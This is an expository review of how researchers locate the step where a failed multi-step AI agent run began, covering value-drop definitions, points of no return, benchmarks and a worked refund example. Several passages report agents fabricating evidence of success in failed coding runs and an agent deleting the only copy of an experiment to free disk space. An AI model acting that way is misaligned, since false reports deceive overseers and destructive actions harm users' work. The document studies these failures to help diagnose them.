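# Locating the Step Where a Multi-Step Agent Failure Began

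## Agent runs, mistakes and the question of when a failure began

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs a command or calls a service, gets a response, and chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory or trace, is one complete attempt at a task. It is recorded as a sequence of *steps*, each consisting of one action by the agent and the response from its tools or environment. The record usually includes the agent's written reasoning too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) treats this record as the main material for debugging, since many failures are visible nowhere else. Runs are long. Resolving one reported issue in a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and the 1,140 failed runs collected from five sources in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang,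 Feng and colleagues, 2026) average 156 steps.

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying the step responsible for a failed run and, when several agents work together, the responsible agent. People and language models acting as *judges* do this by reading the run's record. The task is hard, and the answers vary. When two of the computer-science students who annotated LongRCA Bench read the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The students all used the same written definition of the root cause, but other research groups use different ones, so part of the disagreement in the field is about what "began" means.

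### Why failures surface late

A conventional program that hits a bug often stops with an error message near the faulty line. An agent seldom stops, because it gets a response, produces a plausible next action and carries on. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's directory failed without printing anything, and the agent went on as though the command had worked. By step 6 it had settled into the wrong directory. It wrote every page of the site there and saw no error message until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository. The command at step 23 was sensible, so someone who starts from that message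 will not find the mistake at that step.

Zhao and colleagues marked the same three moments in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that work through a command line. The error that determined the failure came at a median of step 7, recovery stopped being possible at about step 12, and the first visible sign came at about step 16. The median run was 27 steps long. The gaps between these medians are a little misleading, because within a single run the median distance from the error to the loss of recoverability was one step. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent did not recover. All seven models date from 2025, so the exact step numbers may not carry over to current agents.

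The delay also appears in other collections. In LongRCA Bench, the root cause occurs a median of 48 steps before the run ends. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs end on a step that looks correct on its own.

Reading backwards from the end is therefore a poor method, but reading forwards to the first thing that looks wrong can also mislead, because a wrong step does not by itself explain a failure. A *mistake* is a step that is wrong by some standard of correct conduct, whether or not it affects the outcome. The standard might be the agent's instructions, a written policy, or what a competent person would have done with the information available at that moment. Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of successful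 runs.

Mistakes also come in clusters. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of the increase comes from later steps building on an earlier wrong result, and some may come from hard stretches of a task, where any step is likely to go wrong. Whatever the cause, the record of a failed run tends to contain several candidates for the step that mattered.

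### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems had a vocabulary for this long before language-model agents existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech conflates. A *failure* is an event that occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

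Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault can lie dormant until some input or condition activates it, and then it produces an error. As the computation proceeds, that error turns into further errors. A failure occurs if one of them reaches the boundary where the user receives the service. An error that has not yet been detected is *latent*.

In the website run, the fault is the unchecked command at step 2. The error is the mismatch that follows: the agent is in one directory, but all its later actions assume it is in another. This error stays latent for about twenty steps, until it is detected through the message at step 23. The failure is the finished product, which does not pass the task's tests.

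Several points in the 2004 taxonomy apply directly to agents. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system never uses the affected part of the state or because something overwrites it in time. Similarly, an agent can recover from a mistake. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults. The word "adjudged" in their definition of a fault is important because a fault has causes of its own, so somebody has to decide how far back to go.

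The agent literature does not follow these definitions. Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a bad step, which is closer to a "fault" in the older taxonomy. Calling a bad step a "mistake" avoids confusing the two meanings of "error".

### The chance of success from a given step

None of this vocabulary measures how much a particular step mattered. For that, it helps that language-model agents usually choose their actions partly at random. The same agent, continuing twice from the same point, may succeed once and fail once, so every point in a run has a chance of success attached to it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, make this the basis of their definitions. Write $h_t$ for the history after $t$ steps, meaning the task plus all actions and responses so far. Then

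$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ \text{budget } B - t\,]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\pi$ is the agent, and $B$ is the number of steps it may take in total. In words, $V(h_t)$ is the probability that this same agent succeeds if it continues from this history with the steps it has left.

Before the first step, $V(h_0)$ is simply the agent's pass rate on the task. At the end of a failed run $V$ is 0. Somewhere in between the whole of the initial chance has gone, and the *value drop* at step $t$,

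$$V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t),$$

measures how much of it went at that step. The drops of a failed run add up to the pass rate it started with. A drop can be negative, when the agent partly recovers.

$V$ depends on the agent and its budget, so the text of the record alone does not determine it. A stronger agent in the same position would have a higher $V$. A run with three steps left may have a low $V$ only because little time remains. Since a step includes the response as well as the action, a drop in $V$ can also come from bad luck, such as a service timing out. Estimating $V$ requires *reruns*, in which an experimenter restores the state at a chosen step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and counts the successes.

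### A worked example: the refund

Suppose a customer-service agent must refund a customer. Its instructions are to apply the company's current refund policy and to check the amount before paying. The run below and its numbers are invented for illustration. $V$ starts at 0.80.

| Step | What the agent does | $V$ after the step | Value drop | What the step marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the ticket | 0.80 | 0 | |
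| 2 | Opens an outdated policy | 0.75 | 0.05 | First deviation |
| 3 | Looks up the order | 0.75 | 0 | |
| 4 | Settles on the outdated rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | Largest value drop |
| 5 | Computes the amount | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
| 6 | Skips a check it was told to make | 0.10 | 0.10 | Point of no return for this agent |
| 7 | Issues an irreversible refund | 0 | 0.10 | Point of no return for any agent |
| 8 | Sends a confirmation | 0 | 0 | |

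Step 2 is the *first deviation*, the earliest mistake in the run, because the instructions call for the current policy. It lowers $V$ very little, since the agent would still usually go on to find the right document. Most of the drop comes at step 4, when the agent adopts the old rule as the basis for everything after it. The arithmetic at step 5 is correct, so the step adds no new mistake, but $V$ still falls slightly because the agent is a little less likely to go back and question the rule once the record contains a definite figure.

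The *point of no return* is the earliest step after which success is impossible or its probability stays below a small stated level. At a level of 0.15, which Shen and colleagues use, this agent reaches it at step 6. The *last recoverable point* is the state just before that step, when the amount has been computed and the check is still to come. A more careful agent that took over after step 6 could still make the check and correct the amount. After step 7 no agent could do so, because the money cannot be recalled. The run then ends with a polite, well-formed message to the customer.

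The table leaves out the dormant fault, to use the older vocabulary. The outdated policy was in the company's files before the run started, and step 2 activated it. A manager could reasonably say that the failure began earlier, when nobody deleted the outdated file.

Real runs of this kind are longer. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 failed runs of a retail agent that had a written policy to follow. The median run was 36 steps long.

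### Four answers, and who needs one

One answer is that a failure began at the first deviation, which is step 2 in the refund run. Another is that it began at the point of no return, which is step 6 for this agent and step 7 for any agent. A third is that it began at the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for its Who&When benchmark. There may also be no single step where the failure began, because the chance of success can fall over several steps.

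These can differ on a real record. Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, and they re-annotated some of the runs in Who&When. In one run, the Who&When label marks a failure that the system recovered from by handing the work from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues instead labeled a later failure in the same record, an invented file path from which the system never recovered.

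The most useful answer depends on who is asking. Developers want to fix the system for future runs, so the early part of the failed run usually matters most to them. In the refund case, they might delete the old policy or have the agent check a document's date before relying on it. Identifying step 7 helps them less, although it might persuade them to require human approval before irreversible payments. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing such runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. For example, three experts spent about 84 hours labeling 184 failures for Who&When, and each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels.

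A controller is a program that watches a run in progress and decides whether to let it continue or restart it. Knowing why the run went wrong is of little use for this decision. The controller should compare $V(h_t)$ with the chance that a fresh start would succeed in the remaining steps. After step 4 of the refund run, continuing has a 0.25 chance of success, while a fresh start has a chance of up to 0.80, minus any reduction from having fewer steps left. After step 7, a restart could do harm by paying the customer twice.

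Stopping runs that look bad also stops some that would have succeeded. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model to predict failure from the recent steps of a coding run. When set to interrupt about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) across four agents. For one of these agents, they accepted a false-alarm rate of 25% and offered each restarted run the code edits from the abandoned one. Its success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% when runs restarted from nothing after the same alarms. An interrupted run may therefore contain work worth keeping, which is lost if the controller can only detect that the run is in trouble.

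The last group, trainers, improve an agent by rewarding some of its behaviour and penalising the rest. They have to decide how much of the reward or penalty each step should get, a problem called *credit assignment*. The simplest scheme scores only the final outcome, but this gives every step of a run the same signal, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *My FAULT*. In the refund run, the agent would get the same penalty for reading the ticket as for skipping the check.

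## The first deviation from correct behaviour

A trainer who wants to penalise only part of a failed run could start with the earliest wrong step. Anyone with a record of the run can look for that step without restarting the agent or restoring a database to its mid-run state. The search also produces a single step number, which makes it easy to grade judges and build training data.

The main argument for this definition is that an early mistake affects later steps. Once an agent's plan contains a false belief, the agent may act on it sensibly for dozens of steps, and correcting one of those steps leaves the belief in place. Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort 6,967 mistakes into new ones and ones that followed from an earlier mistake. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. It was also much lower for faulty actions (35%) than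 for faulty reasoning (69%), so a developer who fixes the most visible errors, such as rejected commands, will often be fixing the results of earlier mistakes. These shares depend on the model's judgement of cause and effect, which was not tested by rerunning the agent.

### First-error labels in mathematics

The practice comes from research on mathematical solutions written by language models. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label solutions one step at a time. They then used only the labels up to the first incorrect step to train a model that scores each step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the same idea into a test in which the task is to identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or state that there is none.

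Stopping at the first error makes sense for a written derivation. If line 4 is false, anything that lines 5 to 12 derive from it has no support, even if the final answer happens to be right. An agent, however, can recover from an error because its environment responds to what it does. For example, a failing test can reveal a bad edit to a program, and the agent can undo the edit.

### Traverse and Scout

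Traverse, a benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, applies the format to agents. It contains 1,423 runs, totalling 44,341 steps, in which agents repair software, work in a computer terminal or analyse biological data. Of these runs, 885 have a marked first mistake and the other 538 count as fully correct.

Under the Traverse rubric, a step is wrong if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to something that changes the state of the task, rather than just reading a file. The decision must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. And it must send the task "away from any path that could still solve it".

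That last condition requires more than a deviation. Read literally, it would rule out recovery, yet Rahman and colleagues accept that a run can contain an error and still succeed. They also instruct the judges to look for an error that contributes to a wrong outcome. The labels therefore combine whether a step was wrong with whether it mattered, and an annotator who sees the agent correct an error two steps later might reasonably leave it unmarked.

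Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The few runs that nobody could settle were dropped. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the biology runs, at least, the annotators could see suggestions from language models while they worked. They were told to check every step themselves, but seeing the same suggestions could still have raised their agreement.

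Six language models then tried to find the marked step. On software repair, they named the exact step in between 7.2% of runs (Claude Opus 4.6) and 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). On terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 32.3%. Wrong answers were often close to the marked step. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. On the much shorter biology runs, it found the exact step in 63.2%. All six models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

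The same team trained a small model, Scout, to do this job. It has 4 billion parameters and learned from 1,904 software and terminal runs, first by imitating written analyses that matched the human labels and then by reinforcement learning. The reward for the second stage had to deal with an awkward fact, which is that more than 90% of the steps are correct. If the reward were the average of Scout's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, a model that called everything correct would already score 0.5. For a failed run, Rahman and colleagues instead used

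$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict on the whole run is right}],$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout leaves unflagged and $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it catches. The product is zero if Scout flags nothing, and also if it flags everything.

On 258 runs held out from training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger frontier models. It also improved success rates when used to choose among an agent's attempts at a task. The chosen attempts succeeded on 90.2% of terminal tasks, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by the best of three agents, and on 78.0% of software issues, compared with 76.8%. In biology, which was absent from its training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. These gains are good evidence that Scout can distinguish good runs from bad ones, but weaker evidence for its step labels, because the choice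 uses only its estimate of the probability that a whole run is correct.

### Deviation from what?

Identifying a deviation requires a standard of correct behaviour. Traverse relies on a careful reader's judgement, and researchers have also used written rules, correct plans and statistics from successful runs.

Written rules are the easiest to check. They include company policies, the user's instructions and tool schemas, which list the inputs a tool accepts. Barke and colleagues turn such rules into constraints and check a run against them step by step. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) annotated the error responsible for each of 400 failures in simulated customer service. Among the errors whose category the annotators agreed on, 52.4% conflicted with the task's instructions and 46.3% contradicted something the agent had already seen, such as a tool's output. But a checker given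 only the instructions would miss the second group.

But some mistakes are very hard to detect without the rules. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the opening part of a coding run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model caught 3% of the cases caused by a neglected requirement when it knew only the task's name, and 22% when it also had the core requirements.

When a correct plan exists, it gives a more objective test. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used simulated airline and retail tasks with known correct actions, where success depends on the final state of a database. In each failed run, they looked for the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained such a change, since in most cases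 the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable. This test ignores harmless departures from the plan, such as looking up the order before the policy, which a stricter test would flag as errors. That is sensible when a task has several good solutions, but the test also misses any wrong belief that has not yet led the agent to change the database.

Statistical methods need neither rules nor a plan. *Error Trace Regression* compares each step with a reference distribution of healthy runs, then uses the step's position and how unusual it is to estimate the chance that the run is bound to fail. On three agent benchmarks, its sensitivity for the root-cause step was 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability the model gave to each step. The median location error fell by 4.1 steps. Sensitivity doesn't measure how many other steps a method wrongly flags, which matters a lot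 to a developer who has to read them.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, a system that learns from about 100 successful runs how a language model's internal state normally changes from step to step, then flags steps in a failed run that depart from this pattern. On runs like those it was trained on, OAT had an F1 score of 0.435. (F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that are flagged.) GPT-5 scored 0.181 when asked directly, but a standard outlier detector that treats each step separately scored 0.411, so most of the advantage over GPT-5 did not require modelling the whole sequence. OAT sometimes missed the root cause and gave high scores to later steps where the agent described the problem.

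How common a step is does not reliably show whether it is correct. Zhao and colleagues found that most successful runs also contain mistakes, so a collection of "healthy" runs will include many recurring mistakes that look normal. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* adds that someone has to verify the successful runs, which can become outdated when the agent or its tasks change.

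A reader can recognise mistakes that rules and statistics miss, but readers can disagree about which steps are wrong. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every wrong step in 50 failed runs and cite specific evidence for each one. The annotators still agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54.

All this can change which step is labelled as the first deviation in the refund run. The agent's instructions call for the current policy, so a rule-checker flags step 2, where the agent opens the outdated one. A comparison with the correct database changes would find no error until step 7, when the refund is paid. If agents in successful runs often open the old policy first and then replace it with the current one, a statistical detector would treat step 2 as normal and might first flag step 4, where the agent settles on the old rule. Someone reading the run could argue for step 2 or step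 4.

Which step counts as the first deviation also depends on how it is defined. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 88 failed runs from Who&When and mark the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Claude chose the step that people had labelled as the decisive error in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later step in 11. The earlier step was usually a plan or list of facts that already contained a wrong assumption, and the human-labelled step acted on that assumption. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step, the human-labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired. Because Claude made one set of labels and people made the other, the definitions may not explain the whole difference.

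### Mistakes that the agent repairs

The most serious problem for this definition is that agents often repair their mistakes. Qi and colleagues annotated 50 failed runs in detail and found 381 mistakes, or 7.6 per run. They set aside the one critical error in each run and tracked the other 331. The agent later repaired 205 of them (61.9%), and 104 (31.4%) persisted to the end. The remaining 22 were never repaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the count. Agreement on these outcomes was low (a kappa of 0.38), although Qi and colleagues kept only labels on which all three annotators agreed. The counts also do not show in what share of runs the first mistake was repaired.

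One of their airline cases shows how this can happen. A customer wanted to move two flights and perhaps upgrade to business class, with a budget of $200. At step 9 the agent searched for flights without applying the customer's time window, but its next turn still produced a suitable option. At step 13 it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy required the same cabin on every flight in a booking. The agent then tried to make this upgrade, mistook the rejected payments for a problem with the customer's cards and transferred the customer to a human. The human annotators chose step 25, although the first deviation was at step 9. Correcting step 9 would not have prevented the upgrade error.

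Qi and colleagues' method, TrajDebug, keeps track of such repairs. It first lists mistakes, quoting both the wrong commitment and whatever that commitment contradicts. It then groups repeated signs of the same mistake and checks whether the agent resolved it, and whether it left a lasting effect or used up too much of the run. Finally, a language model chooses among the mistakes that still matter. Leaving out the check on repairs and effects lowered average accuracy from 38.6% to 31.3% on the two sets of runs used for this test. Across all seven sets, TrajDebug found the exact step in 34.1% of cases, compared with 25.7% when the same underlying model only read the record.

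Several benchmarks exclude repaired mistakes from the outset. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues accept only an error that remains unrepaired at the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues mark a decisive error, which need not be the first. This gives more sensible labels, but annotators must judge which mistakes affected the outcome, and they often cannot tell from the record alone.

Recovery also seems to separate many successes from failures. Zhao and colleagues found visible signs of error at almost the same rate in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents in successful runs responded to at least one such sign in 92% of cases, compared with 37% in failed runs before recovery became impossible. When agents recovered, they took a median of five steps to do so.

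How much a first mistake matters depends heavily on the kind of task. In the larger collection behind Traverse, Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 343 of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake. The success rate for these runs was 72% in software repair, where tests expose many errors, but only 19% in terminal tasks. In 43% of failed runs, the annotators could not find a first mistake to label.

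### The independent-steps baseline

The first deviation would be the right answer if any mistake ruined the run. Suppose this is the case, and an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing $N$ steps without a mistake is then $p^N$. With $p = 0.99$, this falls below one half at 69 steps. At 156 steps, the average length of the failed runs in LongRCA Bench, it is 0.21.

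In this model, the success probability $V$ is $p^{N-t+1}$ just before a mistake at step $t$ and zero just after it. The first deviation, the point of no return and the decisive error are therefore all the same step.

Now let the agent repair each mistake with probability $r$, at no cost in steps. A step is then fatal with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^N.$$

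With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.6$, the agent succeeds in 76% of 69-step runs, and its chance of success stays above one half until step 173. The first mistake also becomes a less reliable label for where the failure began, because the agent would have repaired it in 17% of the failed runs. If $p$ were 0.95, this share would rise to 48%. The definition therefore works best for agents that rarely make mistakes, and worst for runs like those in Qi and colleagues' sample, which have seven or eight mistakes each.

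Real mistakes are not independent either. In the 1,851 terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, 10.9% of steps were wrong and the average run had 31 steps. If mistakes occurred independently at that rate, only about 3% of runs of average length would be free of them, but 55% of all runs were. Run length varies far too little to explain this gap. Mistakes are concentrated in some runs, so an average value of $p$ predicts very little about how a particular run will go.

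This clustering can support the case for focusing on the first deviation. If an early mistake causes a burst of others, preventing it avoids more than one mistaken step. But if a hard part of the task caused the burst, an agent whose first mistake was corrected would still face that difficulty at the next step. Telling these cases apart requires reruns.

### A small slip or a bad habit

Under this definition, the failure in the refund run began at step 2, when the agent opened the outdated policy. That step lowered the agent's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.75, which is one sixteenth of the total drop over the run. Step 4 accounts for ten times as much, so step 2 is a poor explanation of why this customer got the wrong refund.

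Defenders of the definition can reply that they care about how the agent will serve future customers. Opening a policy without checking its date is a bad habit, and it was nearly harmless here only because the agent usually goes on to find the right document. In another company's files, the agent might have no chance to correct the mistake. The recovery rates from software repair and terminal work support this reply, because they suggest that the environment often determines whether a mistake gets fixed.

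A definition based on the outcome would also miss some damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, yet the run passed its final check. People applying standards of conduct can judge that step wrong whatever the result, but only if they notice it. A separate safety audit of the same collection found 65 unsafe actions, and human annotators had labelled 54% of them as correct.

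I think the reply is right about what developers should fix, but it needs evidence from more than one run. The agent could open one outdated document by chance. If it opens old policies in thirty runs out of a hundred, it has a tendency to do so, and the developer can measure how often those runs end in a wrong refund.

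## The point after which the run could not be saved

The repairs that Qi and colleagues counted suggest another answer to where a failure begins. While an agent can still fix a mistake, the mistake has put the task at risk but has not yet made it fail, just as a traveller who boards the wrong train can still make a meeting if there is time to change trains. On this view, the failure begins at the step after which the agent can no longer succeed.

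If a failure starts at the point after which the run could not be saved, mistakes that the agent repairs don't count. A controller can also use this point to recognize when further steps can't help. Agents often continue long after it. Zhao and colleagues found that only 18% of failed coding runs ended soon after the point where they judged that the agent could no longer recover. In another 24%, a median of 21 steps remained, and the agent spent most of them repairing the wrong problem. Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the same point.

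Much depends, though, on what it means for recovery to be over.

### Three meanings of "unrecoverable"

Papers on agent failures use the word "unrecoverable" for at least three different claims. The weakest is that the agent did not recover in that particular run. A stronger claim is that the agent would nearly always fail if it were rerun many times from the same point. The strongest is that no agent, however capable, could have recovered with the actions the environment still allowed. The refund run became unrecoverable at a different step under each of these meanings.

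| Claim | How to check it | Step in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not recover | Read the rest of the record | 2: it opens the outdated policy and never replaces it |
| This agent could hardly recover | Rerun the agent from that point | 6: it skips the check, and $V$ falls to 0.10 |
| No agent could recover | Work out what the environment still allows | 7: it issues the irreversible refund |

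After step 2, $V$ was still 0.75, so the same agent would have issued the correct refund three times out of four from that point. Some annotators would call that position unrecoverable.

The website run shows the same gap in a real record. Zhao and colleagues say the run became unrecoverable at step 6, but only in the weakest sense. When the error message came at step 23, the agent could still have found the real repository and copied the finished pages into it from the wrong directory. Step 6 was therefore probably not a point of no return in either of the stronger senses.

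In 60.9% of the failed runs, at least one step separated the decisive error from the point after which the run could not be saved. The gap was three steps or more in 43.9% of runs and more than ten steps in 239 of the 1,184. These measures of the time available for recovery depend on how annotators chose the end point. They placed it where they saw no later recovery, so an agent that gave up too early could receive the same label as one in a hopeless position.

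An agent can leave an error unrepaired and still complete its task. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors, usually within two or three steps. They completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error and in 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. So in a failed run, the agent might still have been able to complete the task after the earliest unrepaired error.

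The same data suggest that recovery depends on the agent. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Each model was recovering from its own errors, so the agents did not face exactly the same positions. Still, these differences make it hard to believe that the record of a run alone can show whether a position was hopeless.

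### The earliest failure without a recovery

Barke and colleagues built their benchmark around this idea. It contains 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task, including retail service, cloud incidents, software development and web research. Annotators read each run twice. They first marked every failure, any point where the agent did not make progress towards a correct outcome, even if it recovered later. They then chose the *critical failure*, the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover.

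In the first pass, annotators marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. That is 6.7 failures per run, compared with about 1.3 for each of the other two systems (55 failures in 42 runs of a system for cloud incidents, and 52 in the 39 retail runs). Many runs of those two systems have only one candidate for the critical failure, so choosing it is often trivial, but it is a real problem for Magentic-One.

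Part of the difference comes from the broad definition of a failure. One Magentic-One run has 22 marked failures, including a long series of steps where the browsing agent again failed to find information for the requested date. Qi and colleagues might have counted these as repeated signs of one mistake.

Barke and colleagues' definition leads them to disagree with the Who&When label in one run. The label is step 3, where the browsing agent could not get reliable access to some documents. Barke and colleagues marked failures there and at step 17, where the same agent could not download and search a PDF, but they treated both as recovered once the file-reading agent took over. They placed the critical failure at step 33, where the file-reading agent invented a file path.

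They are right that step 3 did not determine the outcome. Their claim that step 33 made recovery impossible is harder to accept, because they note in their annotation that the agent had already downloaded the file and saved it under another path. The agent might have found it by listing the folder's contents.

Barke and colleagues' definitions also shift between failures the agent could not recover from and failures it did not recover from. They introduce the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, and their conclusion refers to where recovery becomes impossible, but they ask annotators only for a failure from which the agent "does not recover". Annotators can judge this by reading the record, and three people who annotated the same 30 runs did so consistently, with a mean kappa of 0.89. But their agreement about what happened in the run cannot establish what would have happened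 if the agent had continued differently.

### The earliest inevitable failure

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, give a formula for the strong idea. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems. Write $\mathcal T_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ steps of a run, $\mathcal C(\mathcal T_{\le t})$ for all the ways in which the system could continue from there, and $\Omega$ for the outcome of a complete run, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The step responsible for the failure is

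$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \Omega(\mathcal T_{\le t} \oplus \mathcal T') = 0 \ \text{ for all } \mathcal T' \in \mathcal C(\mathcal T_{\le t})\,\},$$

where $\oplus$ joins the steps already taken to a possible continuation. In words, it is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

This condition is very hard to meet for systems that choose their actions partly at random, because there is usually some small chance that the agent will notice the problem, however badly the run is going. In the refund run, the agent still has a 0.10 chance of success after step 6, so the formula gives step 7. When the task is to answer a question, an agent could in principle guess correctly at the last moment, so failure would not be inevitable until it submitted a wrong answer.

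Of the 220 runs, 176 come from two benchmarks of questions for general-purpose assistants, where the formula would usually select a very late step. But Chen and colleagues report that the labelled steps cluster early in the run in two of the three systems. The three annotators seem to have used a looser, more sensible idea of inevitability. They worked from the record and agreed moderately on the step in the first round, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

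Chen and colleagues also have a rule about checks. Suppose one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier meant to catch such inventions lets it through. The rule assigns the failure to the verifier's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. In the refund run, the rule assigns the failure to step 6, where the agent skips a check it had been told to make. The formula gives a different step because it depends on what could still happen, while the rule depends on whose job it was to prevent the failure.

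The rule helps developers find which safeguard failed, but it can assign blame oddly. In a system with no verifier, inventing the same fact might be the responsible step. Adding a careless verifier would then shift the blame away from the agent that invented it, even though that agent behaved no better than before.

Courts have faced a similar choice. In the English case *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a public road with its legs tied, and a speeding wagon hit and killed it. The owner's carelessness would normally have defeated his claim, but he won because the driver could have avoided the animal by taking ordinary care. American courts developed this reasoning into the doctrine of *last clear chance*, which most states later replaced with rules that divide the damages by each side's fault. Unlike a court deciding who bears a loss, a developer can repair both the agent that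 invents facts and the verifier that misses them.

### Dead ends

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, has a precise definition of a state from which no agent could recover. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) call a state a *dead end* if every course of action from it is certain to lead to an undesired ending, possibly after many more steps. This delay makes dead ends hard to learn about, because the penalty can arrive long after the action that led to the dead end.

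In the notation used here, a history is a dead end when

$$\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(h_t) = 0,$$

where the maximum covers every agent $\pi'$ that could take over with the remaining steps. The best possible agent does at least as well as the actual one, so the actual agent's point of no return can never come later than the dead end. In the refund run, these are steps 6 and 7. Fatemi and colleagues use dead ends to guide exploration during training: the more likely an action is to lead to one, the less often the agent should try it.

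The clearest cases of a run that cannot be saved involve actions that affect the outside world. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's local state does not undo what it has already done to other services. A developer could restore the refund agent's files to their state before step 7, but the customer would still have the money. Wang and colleagues add that agent software often keeps no record of which outside effects have already taken place. An experimenter who reruns the agent in a simulated shop, where every payment can be reset, might conclude that the run was still recoverable when in the real shop it was not.

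### Certifying the point with reruns

Few failures contain anything as clear-cut as an irreversible payment. For the others, Shen and colleagues measure the point of no return for a particular agent. They rerun the agent many times from a chosen step $s$ and compute an upper confidence bound $U_s$ on its chance of success. The *certified point of no return* is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\max_{s \ge t} U_s \le \epsilon.$$

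This point is the earliest step from which the bound stays at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ at 0.15 and use a one-sided 95% bound, normally from 24 reruns at the step. If all 24 fail, the bound is about 0.10 and the step qualifies. A single success raises the bound to about 0.17, so the step does not qualify.

This means the certified point tends to come later than the true one. After step 6 of the refund run, the true value of $V$ is 0.10, which is below the threshold. But there is only about an 8% chance that all 24 reruns from there would fail, so an experimenter would usually have to wait until step 7 to certify the failure. More reruns would narrow the gap. A certified point is good evidence that the agent had very little chance of success left, but weaker evidence that it still had a reasonable chance one step earlier.

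Shen and colleagues applied the method to 47 failed software repairs by one agent and found a certified point in every run. This is expected because a failed run always ends with $V$ at zero. The point came a median of 6 steps after the largest value drop. During those steps, the agent had already lost much of its chance of success, but no one could yet say with confidence that the run was lost.

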